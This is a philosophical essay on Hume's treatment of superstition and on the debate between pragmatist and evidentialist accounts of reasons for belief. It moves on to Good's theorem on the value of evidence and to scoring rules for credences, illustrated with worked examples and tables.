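Garrett's reply deals better with the case of the theologian, since an argument that breaks the rules is bad no matter when the theologian came across it. But the rules are standards for what counts as evidence for a cause. If they are the reason superstition is excluded, then a standard of benefits excludes it only if the rules themselves are justified by their benefits. Hume could say that they are, because people who ignore them sow at the wrong season and take the wrong medicine. He would then have to show that applying the rules everywhere is useful, even to questions on which a mistake harms nobody.

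Superstition sometimes consoles people. A widow, for example, might hear the stairs creak every evening and conclude that her late husband is watching over her. The thought is vivid, and she longs for it to be true. She sleeps better because of it, is kinder to her children, and has no wish to persecute anyone. Qu's explanation of superstition fits her poorly because the belief relieves her melancholy. She does well on all of Ridge's criteria. Garrett's reply still rules out her inference, since stairs also creak in houses where nobody has died, but it would do so no matter how much the belief helped her.

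A defender of benefits might do better to judge the widow's disposition instead of her belief. Hume assessed character by its usual effects, so a generous person who has no opportunity to help anyone is still virtuous. Qu uses this idea to construct the most plausible version of the reading. People who believe whatever consoles them usually come to harm, as when a man decides that the lump in his neck is harmless. On this view, we could criticise the widow's disposition even though it happens to do her good.

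Whether the criticism is fair depends on how broad her disposition is. If she would also ignore a lump in her neck, she has a dangerous habit and has been lucky so far. But if she sees a doctor promptly, reads contracts closely and believes without evidence only that her husband is near, her disposition is much narrower, and it may do good in most of the people who share it.

### How much depends on the danger

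Hume has not said that philosophy is more accurate, so he needs his factual claim about dangerous and ridiculous errors. To work out how much that claim can prove, let *a* be the share of a guide's conclusions that people act on, *p* the chance that a conclusion is correct, *G* the gain from acting on a correct one and *L* the loss from acting on a mistake. Leaving aside the pleasure of holding the beliefs, the average benefit of each conclusion is *a* × [*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*].

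Suppose that superstition and philosophy are each right half the time, that a correct conclusion brings a gain of 1, and that a mistake brings a loss of 3. The part in square brackets is then −1. If people act on nine in ten of their superstitions but only one in ten of their philosophical conclusions, their average loss is 0.9 from superstition and 0.1 from philosophy. Philosophy is better because people act on it less often. Having no guide at all would be better still, which is why Hume has to say that the human mind can hardly ever rest content with everyday matters.

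If both guides were right 80% of the time, the part in brackets would be +0.2. Superstition would then have an average benefit of 0.18 and philosophy only 0.02. So philosophy's lack of influence counts in its favour only if speculation does more harm than good. Hume could answer that superstition is hardly ever right, and he very likely thought so. A pragmatist may use that claim as evidence about harm, but it is a claim about truth, and the comparison between dangerous and ridiculous errors cannot support it.

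This argument is also in some tension with Hume's reasons for doing philosophy. One was his ambition to instruct mankind, which he could not do if nobody acted on what he wrote. He also knew that philosophers sometimes change how people live. He mentions the Cynics, the ancient school that scorned wealth and social convention, whose purely philosophical reasoning led them into conduct as extravagant as that of "any Monk or Dervise". The French Revolution began fifty years after the *Treatise*, and Robespierre, who presided over much of its Terror, was a devoted reader of Rousseau. Hume qualified his claim with "generally speaking", so these examples do not refute him, but they suggest that philosophy is safe only while few people take it seriously.

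The claim about religion is also a generalisation. It gives a strong reason to avoid the superstitions behind a massacre, but almost no reason to avoid the widow's. Experiments can partly settle whether a particular superstition helps the people who hold it. Hume wanted to reject all superstition, but the average effects of superstition cannot justify that.

### Hume on dangerous opinions

Hume elsewhere condemned a way of arguing that looks very much like this one. In a passage from Book 2 of the *Treatise* that Qu quotes, he objects to attempts to refute a hypothesis by pointing to its dangerous consequences for religion and morality. An absurd opinion is certainly false, he says, "but 'tis not certain an opinion is false, because 'tis of dangerous consequence". He made the same point in his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Even in the conclusion to Book 1, one paragraph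 after he recommends philosophy as safe and agreeable, he complains about hypotheses "embrac'd merely for being specious and agreeable". As long as philosophers accept these, he says, we will never have steady principles or sentiments that agree with common practice and experience.

Hume can consistently say all this. Someone can refuse a dangerous guide without thinking that everything the guide says is false. The word "merely" also suggests that agreeableness might still count for something. Qu acknowledges this last point but thinks it goes against the tone of the passage. He also thinks the remark about dangerous opinions rules out judging beliefs even partly by their danger. That seems too strong, since the remark is about whether an opinion is *false*.

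The remark is a bigger problem for Hume if he means the benefits to show that philosophical beliefs are reasonable as well as worth having. If he is only giving practical advice, he has shown that superstition is imprudent, though the widow could agree that religious wars are terrible and still ask what is wrong with her own belief. If he means that superstition is unreasonable, he is discrediting opinions because they are dangerous, which is roughly what he told other people not to do.

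Qu's main objection is that the reading merges moral merit with epistemic merit. To show that they differ, he imagines a demon who will torment the world unless you let him make you believe that grass is white. It would be morally right to accept, but the belief would still be epistemically wrong. Hume seems to recognise this difference when he says that honest mistakes about how to get what we want are foolish but innocent.

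According to Qu, Hume's moral judgements all evaluate a *person* on the basis of a lasting *disposition*, because of a *feature* of that disposition, namely its usefulness or agreeableness. On the usefulness-and-agreeableness reading, epistemic judgements, which assess how someone forms beliefs, also evaluate a person because of this feature, so only the kind of disposition could distinguish them from moral judgements. But Hume praises a clear head and sound judgement on the same footing as benevolence, because they too are useful and agreeable. Since moral judgements already cover the dispositions that produce beliefs, Qu concludes that nothing distinguishes epistemic judgements from moral ones on this reading.

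Garrett suggested to Qu that moral and epistemic judgements might express two different feelings of approval. Qu doubts that people would so regularly have different feelings about the same person, disposition and feature.

Vitz (2009), in *Doxastic Virtues in Hume's Epistemology*, gives some reason to think that Hume would not have minded. Hume mentions the distinction between intellectual and moral virtues only once in the *Treatise* and the two *Enquiries*, and Vitz thinks he does so to reject it. Hume points out that prudence and discernment also influence what people do. On Vitz's account, when we call someone wise or credulous, we are assessing their character. The assessment depends on whether their mental qualities are useful or agreeable to themselves or others, not on whether they chose those qualities.

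This is a good answer to someone who assumes that virtues must come in two kinds. It is less effective against Qu, who agrees that Hume assesses intelligence morally but thinks there is more to the assessment. A person can have a virtue that is both intellectual and moral and still believe something false on poor grounds, as the demon's victim does. And if credulity is a fault only because of its effects, then "superstitious" is the same sort of criticism as "quarrelsome", and the widow, whose belief has made her gentler and happier, would not deserve to be called superstitious.

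### The *Enquiry* and the passions

Hume may have come to share some of these worries. Qu argues in *The Title Principle (or Lack Thereof) in the Enquiry* that Hume had given up the principle by 1748. In the *Enquiry*, Hume recommends the "academical philosophy", a moderate scepticism named after Plato's school. Its followers doubt, avoid hasty conclusions and keep their inquiries within the limits of ordinary life. He says that this philosophy cannot "mingle itself with any natural affection or propensity", and that it frustrates every passion except the love of truth. In the *Treatise*, by contrast, reasoning has no title to influence us unless it mixes with some propensity.

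Hume also counts this detachment as an advantage. He warns that a passion for philosophy, like one for religion, may only strengthen people's existing inclinations. An anxious person might find arguments for anxiety, and a vain one arguments that flatter him. Qu infers that Hume no longer wanted beliefs to depend on feelings that would be the same whether or not the beliefs were true.

Qu suggests two reasons for the change. Hume had never explained why we should trust only those inclinations that mix with reason. Hume also seems to have doubted that the Title Principle could exclude superstition, since in the *Treatise* he argues against superstition by appealing to its dangers, without mentioning the principle. Schafer treats this appeal as a supplementary argument, but Qu asks why Hume would add an argument of a kind he disapproved of if he already had a better one.

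Qu's case is less certain than he suggests. The love of truth is a propensity that the academical philosophy does not frustrate, so the Title Principle might still apply. Qu answers that Hume never offers the love of truth as a reason to accept the philosophy, and that a person can be curious about superstition too. Hume's own testimony also counts against Qu. Hume wrote in a letter of 1751 that the philosophical principles of the two works were the same, and in his late autobiography that the *Treatise* had failed "more from the manner than the matter". Qu points out that "more" leaves room for some change in the matter, and that Hume later asked readers to judge his philosophy by the later works alone.

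In *Hume's Epistemic Sentimentalism*, Okamura (2022) tries to keep a role for the passions by arguing that Hume's "calm passions" are sensitive to truth and explain what is wrong with superstition. This might deal with the man who fears the thunder. But the widow is calm, and if her belief fails because her calm does not respond to the truth, then the test that excludes it is sensitivity to truth, rather than whether the passion is pleasant or useful.

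Whether or not Hume kept the Title Principle, he continued to mention benefits. In the same *Enquiry*, he recommends moderate scepticism as "both durable and useful" and says that extreme doubts "vanish like smoke" once people have ordinary business to attend to. Qu reads the second remark as a practical response to scepticism, since Hume admits that the doubts are hard to refute.

### Stable beliefs and stable superstitions

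Another interpretation puts stability ahead of usefulness. Loeb (2004), in *Stability and Justification in Hume's Treatise, Another Look*, defends the view that for Hume a belief's justification depends on its stability. A stable belief can be justified even if the person never reflects on it. Reflection adds to the justification only by making the belief more stable. The account is connected with agreeableness, at least in morals, because Loeb's Hume thinks that conflicting moral judgements make us uneasy and that we look for a settled point of view to relieve the discomfort.

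Some of Hume's remarks about imagination fit this interpretation. Earlier in the *Treatise*, he accepts principles that are "permanent, irresistable, and universal", such as the habit of inferring effects from causes, and rejects those that are "changeable, weak, and irregular", which other principles can easily overturn. Loeb does not think irresistibility alone could explain Hume's distinctions, which is a good point, since a phobia can be irresistible. The man who fears thunder would have an unstable belief if he also trusted his experience, because he would eventually miss Mass and hear no thunder that night.

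But superstitions can be very stable. The people of a fishing village might believe for three hundred years that a shrine protects their boats. When a boat sinks, they conclude that someone aboard had sinned, and since everyone has sinned, they always find a culprit. No wreck weakens their belief or makes them uneasy about it. If stability means that people in fact go on believing, their belief is as stable as the habit of expecting fire to burn. Hume even grants that superstition takes a stronger hold on the mind than philosophy does.

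Loeb distinguishes actual stability from stability under reflection, and a defender of his account could require the second, since the villagers might lose their belief if they thought hard about it. But Hume's regress suggests that *every* belief would give way under enough reflection, so a strict version of this requirement would also exclude ordinary beliefs. Loeb thinks the stability account can best support the understanding where people hold its beliefs without intense reflection, which is also how the villagers hold theirs. A moderate amount of reflection might separate the villagers' belief from ordinary ones, but it would have to include comparing the village's losses with those of villages without a shrine. If the belief collapsed then, it would be because of the evidence. The villagers might also explain the comparison away and remain as confident as before.

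Two of Loeb's critics propose different standards. Michael Williams agrees that Hume cares about stability but thinks he means long-term consensus rather than the stability of one person's beliefs. This standard would help against the villagers' superstition if the next village had a rival shrine and the two had to argue about it, but not if the whole coast shared the same shrine. Frederick Schmitt argues that stability cannot account for what Hume says about truth, and that a reliabilist reading fits the texts better. On that reading, justification depends on how reliably a way of forming beliefs leads to true ones. The villagers' reasoning then fails if it would lead them to credit the shrine whether or not it protected anyone, even if they never find out and go on believing contentedly.

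## Whether a belief survives the discovery that it is held for its benefits

If one of the villagers realized that she trusted the shrine only because it calmed her, she would probably begin to doubt that it protected anyone. Many philosophers conclude from cases like this that a benefit is never a reason to believe anything. That conclusion needs further argument, because people might be unable to believe something for its benefits even if the benefits were a reason to believe it. Similarly, a man terrified of needles may be unable to get vaccinated even when he has an excellent reason to.

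### Why the bribe fails

Suppose a stranger offers a shopkeeper $1,000,000 to believe that 2+2=5, and she knows he will pay. She can say the words, but she can't believe them. On Hume's account, people's beliefs, like hiccups, just happen not to respond to the will. The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe" (1973) that this inability is no accident. As *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception* explains his argument, to believe something is to believe that it is true. If the shopkeeper could will herself to believe that 2+2=5, she could do so whether or not it was true, and she would know that she could. She would then know she had produced the belief without regard for the truth, and it is hard to see how she could still treat it as her view of what two and two make.

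Williams's argument shows at most that a person cannot will herself into a belief while remaining aware of how she got it, which is less than he claimed. She could acquire the belief and then forget how she did so. Her diary might even show that she has done this a dozen times, each time losing the belief before she read about it. She would then know that she could believe things at will, but she would not have to regard any of her present beliefs as a product of that power. Williams was still right that the awareness is a problem, because learning that she believes something only because of a payment gives her no reason to think it true.

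*A New Argument for Evidentialism* (Shah 2006) starts from a feature of ordinary deliberation that Shah calls "transparency". The question whether to believe something gives way to the question whether it is true, and the answer to that settles what to believe. Someone who wonders whether to believe that it is snowing, for example, looks out of the window. When the shopkeeper asks herself whether to believe that 2+2=5, she finds herself counting. The money bears only on whether the belief would be nice to have.

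Transparency applies only to conscious deliberation, and Shah accepts that wishful thinking influences belief in other ways. Transparency is also compatible with terrible reasoning. Shah imagines a man who thinks that whatever is good for him is probably true, perhaps because of some law of nature. This man can reason from the benefits of a belief to its truth because he takes the benefits to be evidence. Shah thinks he has accepted an unwarranted principle about evidence. Similarly, the sailor who fears gulls looks at his mast because he wants to know whether a storm is coming, and his deliberation is as transparent as a meteorologist's. Transparency is therefore a problem for people who knowingly believe things for comfort, but it does not rule out superstition.

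### From "cannot" to "no reason"

Richard Foley, a pragmatist whom Shah discusses, agrees that an offer of a million dollars would not persuade anyone that the earth is flat. He regards this as a psychological limit, like the fear of needles. He thinks what counts as a reason depends on a person's ends, so a husband whose wife is having an affair may have good reason to believe she is faithful if that belief would serve his ends better.

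Evidentialism is the view that only evidence can be a reason for belief. To get there from transparency, Shah needs a premise about reasons in general, which he calls the deliberative constraint. His argument is roughly this:

1. Something is a reason for a person to believe a claim only if it could move her towards believing it by serving as a premise in her deliberation about whether to believe it.
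2. In that deliberation, only what she takes to bear on the truth of the claim can move her.
3. So the benefits of a belief are not reasons to believe it.

Shah defends the first premise by saying that reasons are supposed to guide people. When we tell a man that he has a reason to repay a loan, we are giving him advice, and it isn't advice if he could not possibly act on it. So we can't say that he has a reason to jump over the moon, even if it would be wonderful if he did.

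Foley has to reject this premise, and Shah replies that Foley then cannot explain transparency. According to Shah, the concept of belief includes the standard that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Anyone who asks whether to believe something, unlike someone who asks whether to imagine it, has therefore already agreed to decide by whether it is true. A pragmatist might say instead that people deliberate this way because they want true beliefs. But even if the husband wants comfort more than truth, he still can't settle whether his wife is faithful by considering how much happier he would be believing it. The pragmatist also can't say that only evidence causes belief, because wishful thinking does too.

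Leary (*In Defense of Practical Reasons for Belief*, 2016) objects that Shah still has to explain why the standard of correctness for belief should determine what reasons there are to believe something. A portrait is a correct likeness only if it resembles the sitter, but a painter may have good reason to flatter the sitter. Shah could answer that the painter can act on that reason, while a believer cannot believe something for its benefits. That seems a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend again on what people can do.

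How strictly to take "could move her" is also difficult. A surprise party at home is a reason for you to go there, but you can't go for that reason without spoiling the surprise. Schmidt (2021), in *On believing indirectly for practical reasons*, mentions Jonathan Way and Daniel Whiting's reply that the constraint requires only a general capacity to comply with a reason. Leary says that if someone had brainwashed her into thinking all scientists are frauds, their agreement that humans are causing global warming could not move her, but it would still be a reason to believe it. So she takes the relevant ability to be that of normal human beings. She adds that we can at least imagine creatures who believe things because of the benefits of believing them. Shah would have to say that what these creatures have isn't belief.

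### Bringing a belief about

Pragmatists also hold that we can believe for practical reasons. Rinard (2015), in *Against the New Evidentialists*, argues that Shah's requirement is so demanding that it would also rule out practical reasons for *action*, which both sides accept. In her example, you are going snowshoeing and know that wool socks are warmer than cotton ones. That thought gets the socks onto your feet only indirectly, by leading you to form an intention to open a drawer, find them and pull them on, but their warmth is still your reason for wearing them. By analogy, if the shopkeeper takes a pill that makes her believe that 2+2=5, the money is her reason for believing it.

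Rinard's later paper, *Believing for Practical Reasons* (2019), adds an argument that Schmidt reconstructs. Evidence sometimes causes a belief without being the believer's reason for it. Suppose a seriously ill woman avoids her doctors and reads hopeful stories about recovery, because optimism would improve her chances. The stories cause her to believe that she will recover, although she never treats them as grounds for that belief. If the benefit isn't her reason for the belief, she holds it for no reason, even though she had an excellent reason to bring it about. Rinard finds this hard to accept, since we say that someone broke a window for a reason even if he only started a chain of causes that ended in broken glass.

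Shah thinks that the shopkeeper's reasoning ends in an intention to take the pill. The belief comes later, and she doesn't infer it from anything. He gives the same account of Pascal's advice to act like a believer. A doubter who follows it might come to believe because a religious community rewards him for doing so. He might put himself in a position to perceive God, as a biologist has to look through a microscope to learn about amoebae. Or he might come to think that the evidence was better than he had supposed. He doesn't reason from the wager to the existence of God in any of these cases. Shah concedes that if the question were which beliefs to *bring about*, the pragmatist would "win hands down".

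The evidentialist can therefore accept everything that happens in Rinard's cases and describe it differently. In Schmidt's example, someone says that you should be outside because the weather is so nice. This gives you a reason to *go* outside, and it would be absurd to say it to someone locked in for the day. Likewise, a reason to have short hair is a reason to get a haircut. If reasons to be in a state always reduce to reasons for action, then the sick woman's reason to believe that she will recover is only a reason to read the stories. Schmidt doubts that pragmatists can resist this reduction while also holding that people must be able to respond to their reasons. He thinks they would do better to argue that we can sometimes believe *directly* for practical reasons.

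*Radical Pragmatism in the Ethics of Belief* (2020) takes almost the opposite approach, treating beliefs as the predictable results of our actions. *Practical Reasons to Believe, Epistemic Reasons to Act* objects that this seems more natural than it is because philosophers speak of "lowering" one's credence as if it were something a person does. A credence can fall without anyone lowering it, just as a hand can rise without anyone raising it.

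Leary's position is closer to what Schmidt recommends. She imagines that Scully, the sceptical FBI agent in the television series *The X-Files*, has an old report and a new test result, both suggesting that a suspect isn't human. Because Scully treats the report as a reason, she responds more strongly to the test. A benefit could presumably work similarly, by making someone respond more strongly to evidence she already has. This could explain why a worried parent finds a doctor's reassurance so convincing. The money can't work this way for the shopkeeper, who has no evidence that 2+2=5. Leary leaves open whether a benefit could ever produce a belief on its own.

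The dispute is mostly verbal when it concerns the decision to take the pill. Everyone agrees that the shopkeeper has a reason to take it and that the money is no evidence about arithmetic. The dispute matters more the next morning, when she remembers the bribe and wonders why she believes that 2+2=5. Kelly examines the status of such self-induced beliefs in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*. If the money is her reason for believing, remembering it need not disturb her. If it was only her reason for taking the pill, she now has no reason for the belief and ought to drop it. Either way, she is likely to drop it as soon as she sees a customer put down two coins and then two more, unless the pill has also damaged her ability to count. A pragmatist must weigh that damage against the million dollars, which the shopkeeper may soon lose if she cannot count.

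### Evidence for things nobody needs to know

Pragmatists can say that evidence matters because true beliefs are usually useful. According to Syndicate's *Believing Against the Evidence*, McCormick adds in her book that other benefits can sometimes override the evidence.

Kelly has challenged a related view, epistemic instrumentalism, on which evidence for a claim gives people reason to believe it only because believing it serves their aims. He describes cases in which someone has evidence for a claim but believing it would serve none of her aims. For instance, a woman has recorded a football match and doesn't want to know the result until she has watched it, but a stranger on the bus announces the score. She now seems to have a reason to believe that her team lost, though the belief only spoils her evening.

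An instrumentalist might reply that people can't tell in advance which truths they will need, so a general habit of believing the evidence is useful. That explains why the habit is good but gives her no reason to believe the score in this case. The reason could instead come from the aims of her community, which relies on its members to pass on accurate information. The cases may also be less compelling than they look to philosophers. *Normativity in cases of epistemic indifference* reports two studies of laypeople's judgements, in which a significant number of participants found it hard to accept the cases as Kelly had set them up.

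An austere pragmatist can deny that the woman on the bus has any authoritative reason to believe the score. The pragmatist must then add that the woman should forget the score if she could do so without any harm. That sounds sensible, which suggests that Kelly's cases work better against people who want to explain the authority of evidence than against those who reject it.

Anyone who accepts both practical and evidential reasons for belief has to say how they combine. Berker (2018), in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, argues that they could not combine properly and that there are no practical reasons for belief. As Quanbeck and Worsnip explain his point, when two practical options are equally good, a person may take either. A diner who likes two dishes equally, for example, may order whichever she wants. But when the evidence for and against a claim is equally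 good, Berker thinks a person must suspend judgement rather than pick a side. It is then unclear what someone should do when both kinds of reason bear on the same belief.

Quanbeck and Worsnip propose that we should use benefits only to choose among the attitudes that the evidence already permits. If about three in four doctoral students in your friend's field finish their degrees, the evidence may permit you either to believe that your friend will finish or to suspend judgement, and you can choose between them out of loyalty. Under this rule, neither the bribe nor the gull could justify a belief. But the evidence excludes them, so a pragmatist who adopts the rule concedes that benefits alone are not enough. The rule is also hard to accept when the stakes are enormous. Quanbeck and Worsnip describe a demon who will torture your family for eternity unless you believe that 2+2=5, and they acknowledge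 a strong temptation to say that you ought to believe it.

### Confidence that helps to make itself true

The shopkeeper's belief has no effect on arithmetic, but some beliefs affect whether they are true. William James imagined a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a terrible leap, and who is more likely to succeed if she is confident. Suppose her chance of success is 0.5 + 0.3*c*, where *c* is her credence that she will make it. Her credence matches the chance when *c* = 0.5 + 0.3*c*, so *c* is about 0.71.

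| Credence that she will make it | Chance that she will | Credence minus chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.77 | +0.13 |
| 1 | 0.80 | +0.20 |

More confidence is always better for her, even where it is inaccurate. Of a hundred climbers in her position, about 80 would survive if they were all certain of success, but only about 71 if they all had the accurate credence. She will lose her certainty if she knows the formula and thinks about it. She would see that her chance is 0.8 and lower her credence to match, which would reduce the chance to 0.74. A second correction would reduce it to about 0.72, and further corrections would bring it down towards 0.71, so she would do better not to ask how likely she is to succeed.

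Her certainty helps only because she has no choice about jumping. If she could wait for a rescue party with a 0.85 chance of survival, waiting would be better than jumping however confident she was. But if she were already certain she would make the jump, she would choose it as the safer option, lowering her chance of survival by at least five percentage points. She should therefore decide using the accurate credence and become confident afterwards, if she can.

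With a different formula, she might be able to choose the useful belief without any inaccuracy. Suppose her chance is 0.3 when her credence is below 0.5, and 0.9 otherwise. Then a credence of either 0.3 or 0.9 would be accurate if she adopted it. She can't choose between them by asking whether she will make it, because the answer depends on what she believes. If she adopts 0.9 because it gives her a better chance of living, she can admit this without gaining any reason to doubt the belief. James's claim that trusting people can lead them to like you is most persuasive if trust works like this. The sailor can't defend his belief in the same way, because his feelings about gulls don't affect the weather.

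### Applying the standard to itself

Suppose a pragmatist holds that a belief is justified if having it does more good than the alternatives. Suppose also that people who accept this view fare badly. They talk themselves out of seeing doctors, and they stop trusting one another's word because anyone might believe whatever suits them. Believing the pragmatist's standard is then unjustified by that same standard, so the standard is self-undermining.

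The standard for which beliefs are justified might still be correct even if believing it is harmful, because a harmful belief can be true. For example, worrying about insomnia may keep people awake, and a man who learns this may lie awake worrying about his worrying. That gives him a reason to forget the theory, but it doesn't make the theory false. By contrast, the claim that no general claim is true can't be true, because it is itself a general claim.

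An austere pragmatist still has a problem, because she holds that only benefits are authoritative reasons for belief. If accepting her view is harmful, then by her own standard she has no authoritative reason to accept it, even if her arguments for it are excellent. An evidentialist whose theory turned out to be harmful could keep believing it because of the evidence for it. Shah, for example, could do this because his case for evidentialism is that it is part of the best explanation of transparency.

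The pragmatist might try to become an evidentialist for the benefits. If she succeeded completely, she would no longer regard those benefits as a reason to believe evidentialism, so to keep believing it she would need to find evidence for it or forget why she adopted it. But she could adopt the habit of following evidence without changing her theory of justification, just as a surgeon follows a checklist because checklists save lives, without recalculating its value before each operation. When she asks why she believes that it will rain, she can point to the barometer. Remembering that the habit is beneficial gives her no reason to doubt the barometer, whereas remembering the bribe gave the shopkeeper good reason to doubt her sum.

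If accepting the standard were beneficial, the standard would justify its own acceptance, but this would do very little to show that it is correct. The rule "believe whatever comforts you" may also pass its own test, since it may be a comforting thing to believe.

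## When useful beliefs are accurate, and when comfort favours error

A pragmatist who makes a habit of following the evidence assumes that the habit does more good than harm. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a proof that supports this assumption. If a person gives up nothing by looking at some evidence, and will act sensibly on what she learns, she can never expect to do worse by looking before she decides. The proof relies only on decisions and their results, and does not assume that truth is worth having for its own sake.

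### Why free evidence pays

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells it. A bettor is considering a horse called Eclipse, who has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given everything the bettor knows, including that. If a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, both figures are correct. Anyone would rather use the second when betting, but its correctness can't be the reason, since the first is correct too.

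Good's answer was that the second figure is a better guide to action. An example from Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, can illustrate this. Each morning Alice decides whether to take an umbrella. Taking it costs her 1 unit of utility if it rains and 2 if it stays dry, because then she has carried it around for nothing. Leaving it at home costs her 4 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose that her credence in rain is 0.3, and that she could glance at a barometer that falls before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. Over a hundred such mornings, she can expect these losses:

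| Policy | 30 wet mornings | 70 dry mornings | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always take the umbrella | 30 | 140 | 170 |
| Never take it | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Take it only if the barometer has fallen | 48 | 28 | 76 |

Without the barometer, her best policy is to leave the umbrella at home. With the barometer, she still gets wet on six mornings and carries the umbrella needlessly on fourteen, but her total loss falls by more than a third.

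The general proof rests on the same comparison. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be what option *j* contributes to her expected utility through the cases in which the evidence turns out to be *k*. If she decides without looking, she has to choose one option for all the cases, and the best she can get is maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*). If she looks first, she can choose the best option for each piece of evidence, which gives her Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*). The second figure is never lower, because she could always ignore what she saw and choose as she would have without looking. It is higher unless a single option is best whatever she sees. If the barometer could only move Alice's credence to between 0.25 and 0.35, she would leave the umbrella at home regardless, and the two figures would be equal.

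Others proved similar results before Good. Torsell mentions an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1954 proof by the statistician L. J. Savage, and a neglected 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Hosiasson asked why people are more satisfied with a probability the more particulars it takes into account, and her answer, like Good's, was about the gains from acting on it.

The theorem needs several conditions, and Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls its conclusion "clearly false" without them. Getting the evidence must have no drawbacks of its own, including for how the person feels. This condition fails for the woman on the bus, who lost an evening's pleasure by overhearing the football score. Looking must also leave the facts unchanged, but a cook who opens the oven to check on a soufflé may make it collapse. Finally, the person has to respond well to what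 she learns. In Good's proof, she adopts the credence she previously had on the assumption that this evidence would turn up (conditionalization), and then picks the option with the highest expected utility. Someone who knows that she panics whenever the barometer falls might do better not to look at it.

Some of these conditions can be relaxed. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the theorem to evidence that leaves a person uncertain about what she saw, as when Alice reads the barometer in bad light. But *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem fails for people whose credences are imprecise, at least on the plausible existing theories of how such people should choose. This matters because few people have precise credences, such as exactly 0.3.

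Good's theorem is about gathering new evidence, but Ayer's bettor already had hers. Good replied that using existing evidence is like consulting a written record, which is itself an observation. Schurz, in *The requirement of total evidence*, uses Good's proof in this way to justify basing credences on everything one knows.

The sailor who fears gulls therefore has a selfish reason to keep a log. He can watch the weather from the harbour wall at no risk. If he has any doubt about gulls, and the log could change when he sails, he should expect to gain by keeping it. But he calculates this gain using his own credences, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the log will improve them. He might believe that a calm day after a gull means the storm is gathering strength. He would then think he was learning from each calm day he recorded, even as he became more frightened.

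### From decisions to accuracy

Good's theorem gives people a reason to look at evidence, but it doesn't measure how good their credences are. Levinstein measures this with a theorem that the statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989. He assumes that all value is ultimately practical and asks how much a person can be expected to lose through the decisions a credence leads her to make.

When a credence guides only one fixed decision, many inaccurate credences are as useful as the accurate one. Alice expects to lose 2 − *x* by taking her umbrella and 4*x* by leaving it, where *x* is her credence in rain, so she takes it whenever *x* is above 2/5. If the real chance of rain is 0.6, a credence of 0.41 serves her as well as 0.6 does, and so does certainty that it will rain.

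Now let the decision vary. Someone offers Alice a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price *q* that could be anything from 0 to 1. She buys it if her credence is higher than the price. She can go wrong in two ways. If it rains and she turned the ticket down, she has missed a profit of 1 − *q*, and this happens at every price above *x*. If it stays dry and she bought the ticket, she has lost *q*, and this happens at every price below *x*. When all prices are equally likely, her average losses are:

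- if it rains, ∫ₓ¹ (1 − *q*) d*q* = (1 − *x*)²/2
- if it stays dry, ∫₀ˣ *q* d*q* = *x*²/2

A credence of 0.6 therefore costs her 0.08 on average if it rains and 0.18 if it doesn't. This average loss is half the Brier score, a standard way to grade weather forecasts. The score came entirely from profits and losses on tickets, so nobody had to decide in advance that accuracy matters.

If the chance of rain is *p*, her expected loss is *p*(1 − *x*)²/2 + (1 − *p*)*x*²/2, which simplifies to [*p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)²]/2. She cannot change the first term. The second is zero only when *x* equals *p*, so any inaccuracy increases her expected loss. This is the best result a pragmatist could hope for, since a person who wanted only money would want her credence to match the chance.

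It also counts against the sailor. If a storm follows one gull sighting in ten and his credence that a storm is coming is 0.9, his average loss is 0.365, compared with 0.045 for a credence of 0.1. In this case, the evidence for how much he loses by holding his credence is a record of storms.

Real decisions involve some prices more often than others, so Levinstein's general formula weights each price by how likely a person is to face it and how much would be at stake. A homeowner deciding what to pay for fire insurance cares about the difference between a 1 in 100 chance of fire and a 1 in 10,000 chance, but hardly at all about the difference between one in a million and one in ten million. Someone planning a picnic cares mostly about whether rain is more likely than not. Different weights produce different scoring rules, but as long as almost every price has some weight, each rule is strictly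 proper, meaning that a person with any given credence expects that credence to score better than any other.

The weights also affect which evidence is worth collecting. Levinstein imagines that Alice's team has an even chance of winning, which rises to 0.75 if Jake is pitching and falls to 0.25 if he isn't. She can either find out whether Jake is pitching or take a 20% chance of learning the result for certain. Both options can bring her closer to the truth, but which is better depends on the bets she expects to face. If they are spread evenly across the possible odds, she should ask about Jake. If the important ones are at extreme odds, she should take the 20% chance.

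Usefulness stops favouring accuracy when no decision will ever depend on the belief. The widow who thinks her late husband makes the stairs creak may never have to decide anything that depends on whether he does. In that case, every credence she could have about it is equally useful. A pragmatist who counts only usefulness can neither object to her belief nor justify it.

Levinstein also assumes that a credence does not affect whether the event happens, and that the person who has it attaches no value to having it. The first assumption excludes the climber whose confidence improves her jump, and the second excludes credences valued for the comfort they bring.

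Many philosophers would prefer to defend these scoring rules without mentioning bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes several attempts to derive them from the properties a measure of inaccuracy should have. Levinstein thinks it is hard to see why someone who cares only about accuracy should reject a simpler measure, such as the plain distance between a credence and the truth, though he doesn't claim that these attempts must fail. The pragmatist can explain what is special about the proper rules, even though critics usually accuse her of not caring enough about truth.

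### Credences that recommend themselves

Measuring error by plain distance from the truth makes credences self-undermining. The forecaster in the first section, who had a credence of 0.7 and was penalised by her distance from the truth, had a reason to become certain of rain. Similarly, someone with a credence of 0.6 expects an error of 0.48 from that credence and only 0.40 from certainty. The table gives the losses she expects from various credences under this measure and the two kinds of bet.

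| Credence in rain | Tickets at every price | Plain distance | One ticket, priced at 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 (her own) | 0.120 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.125 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
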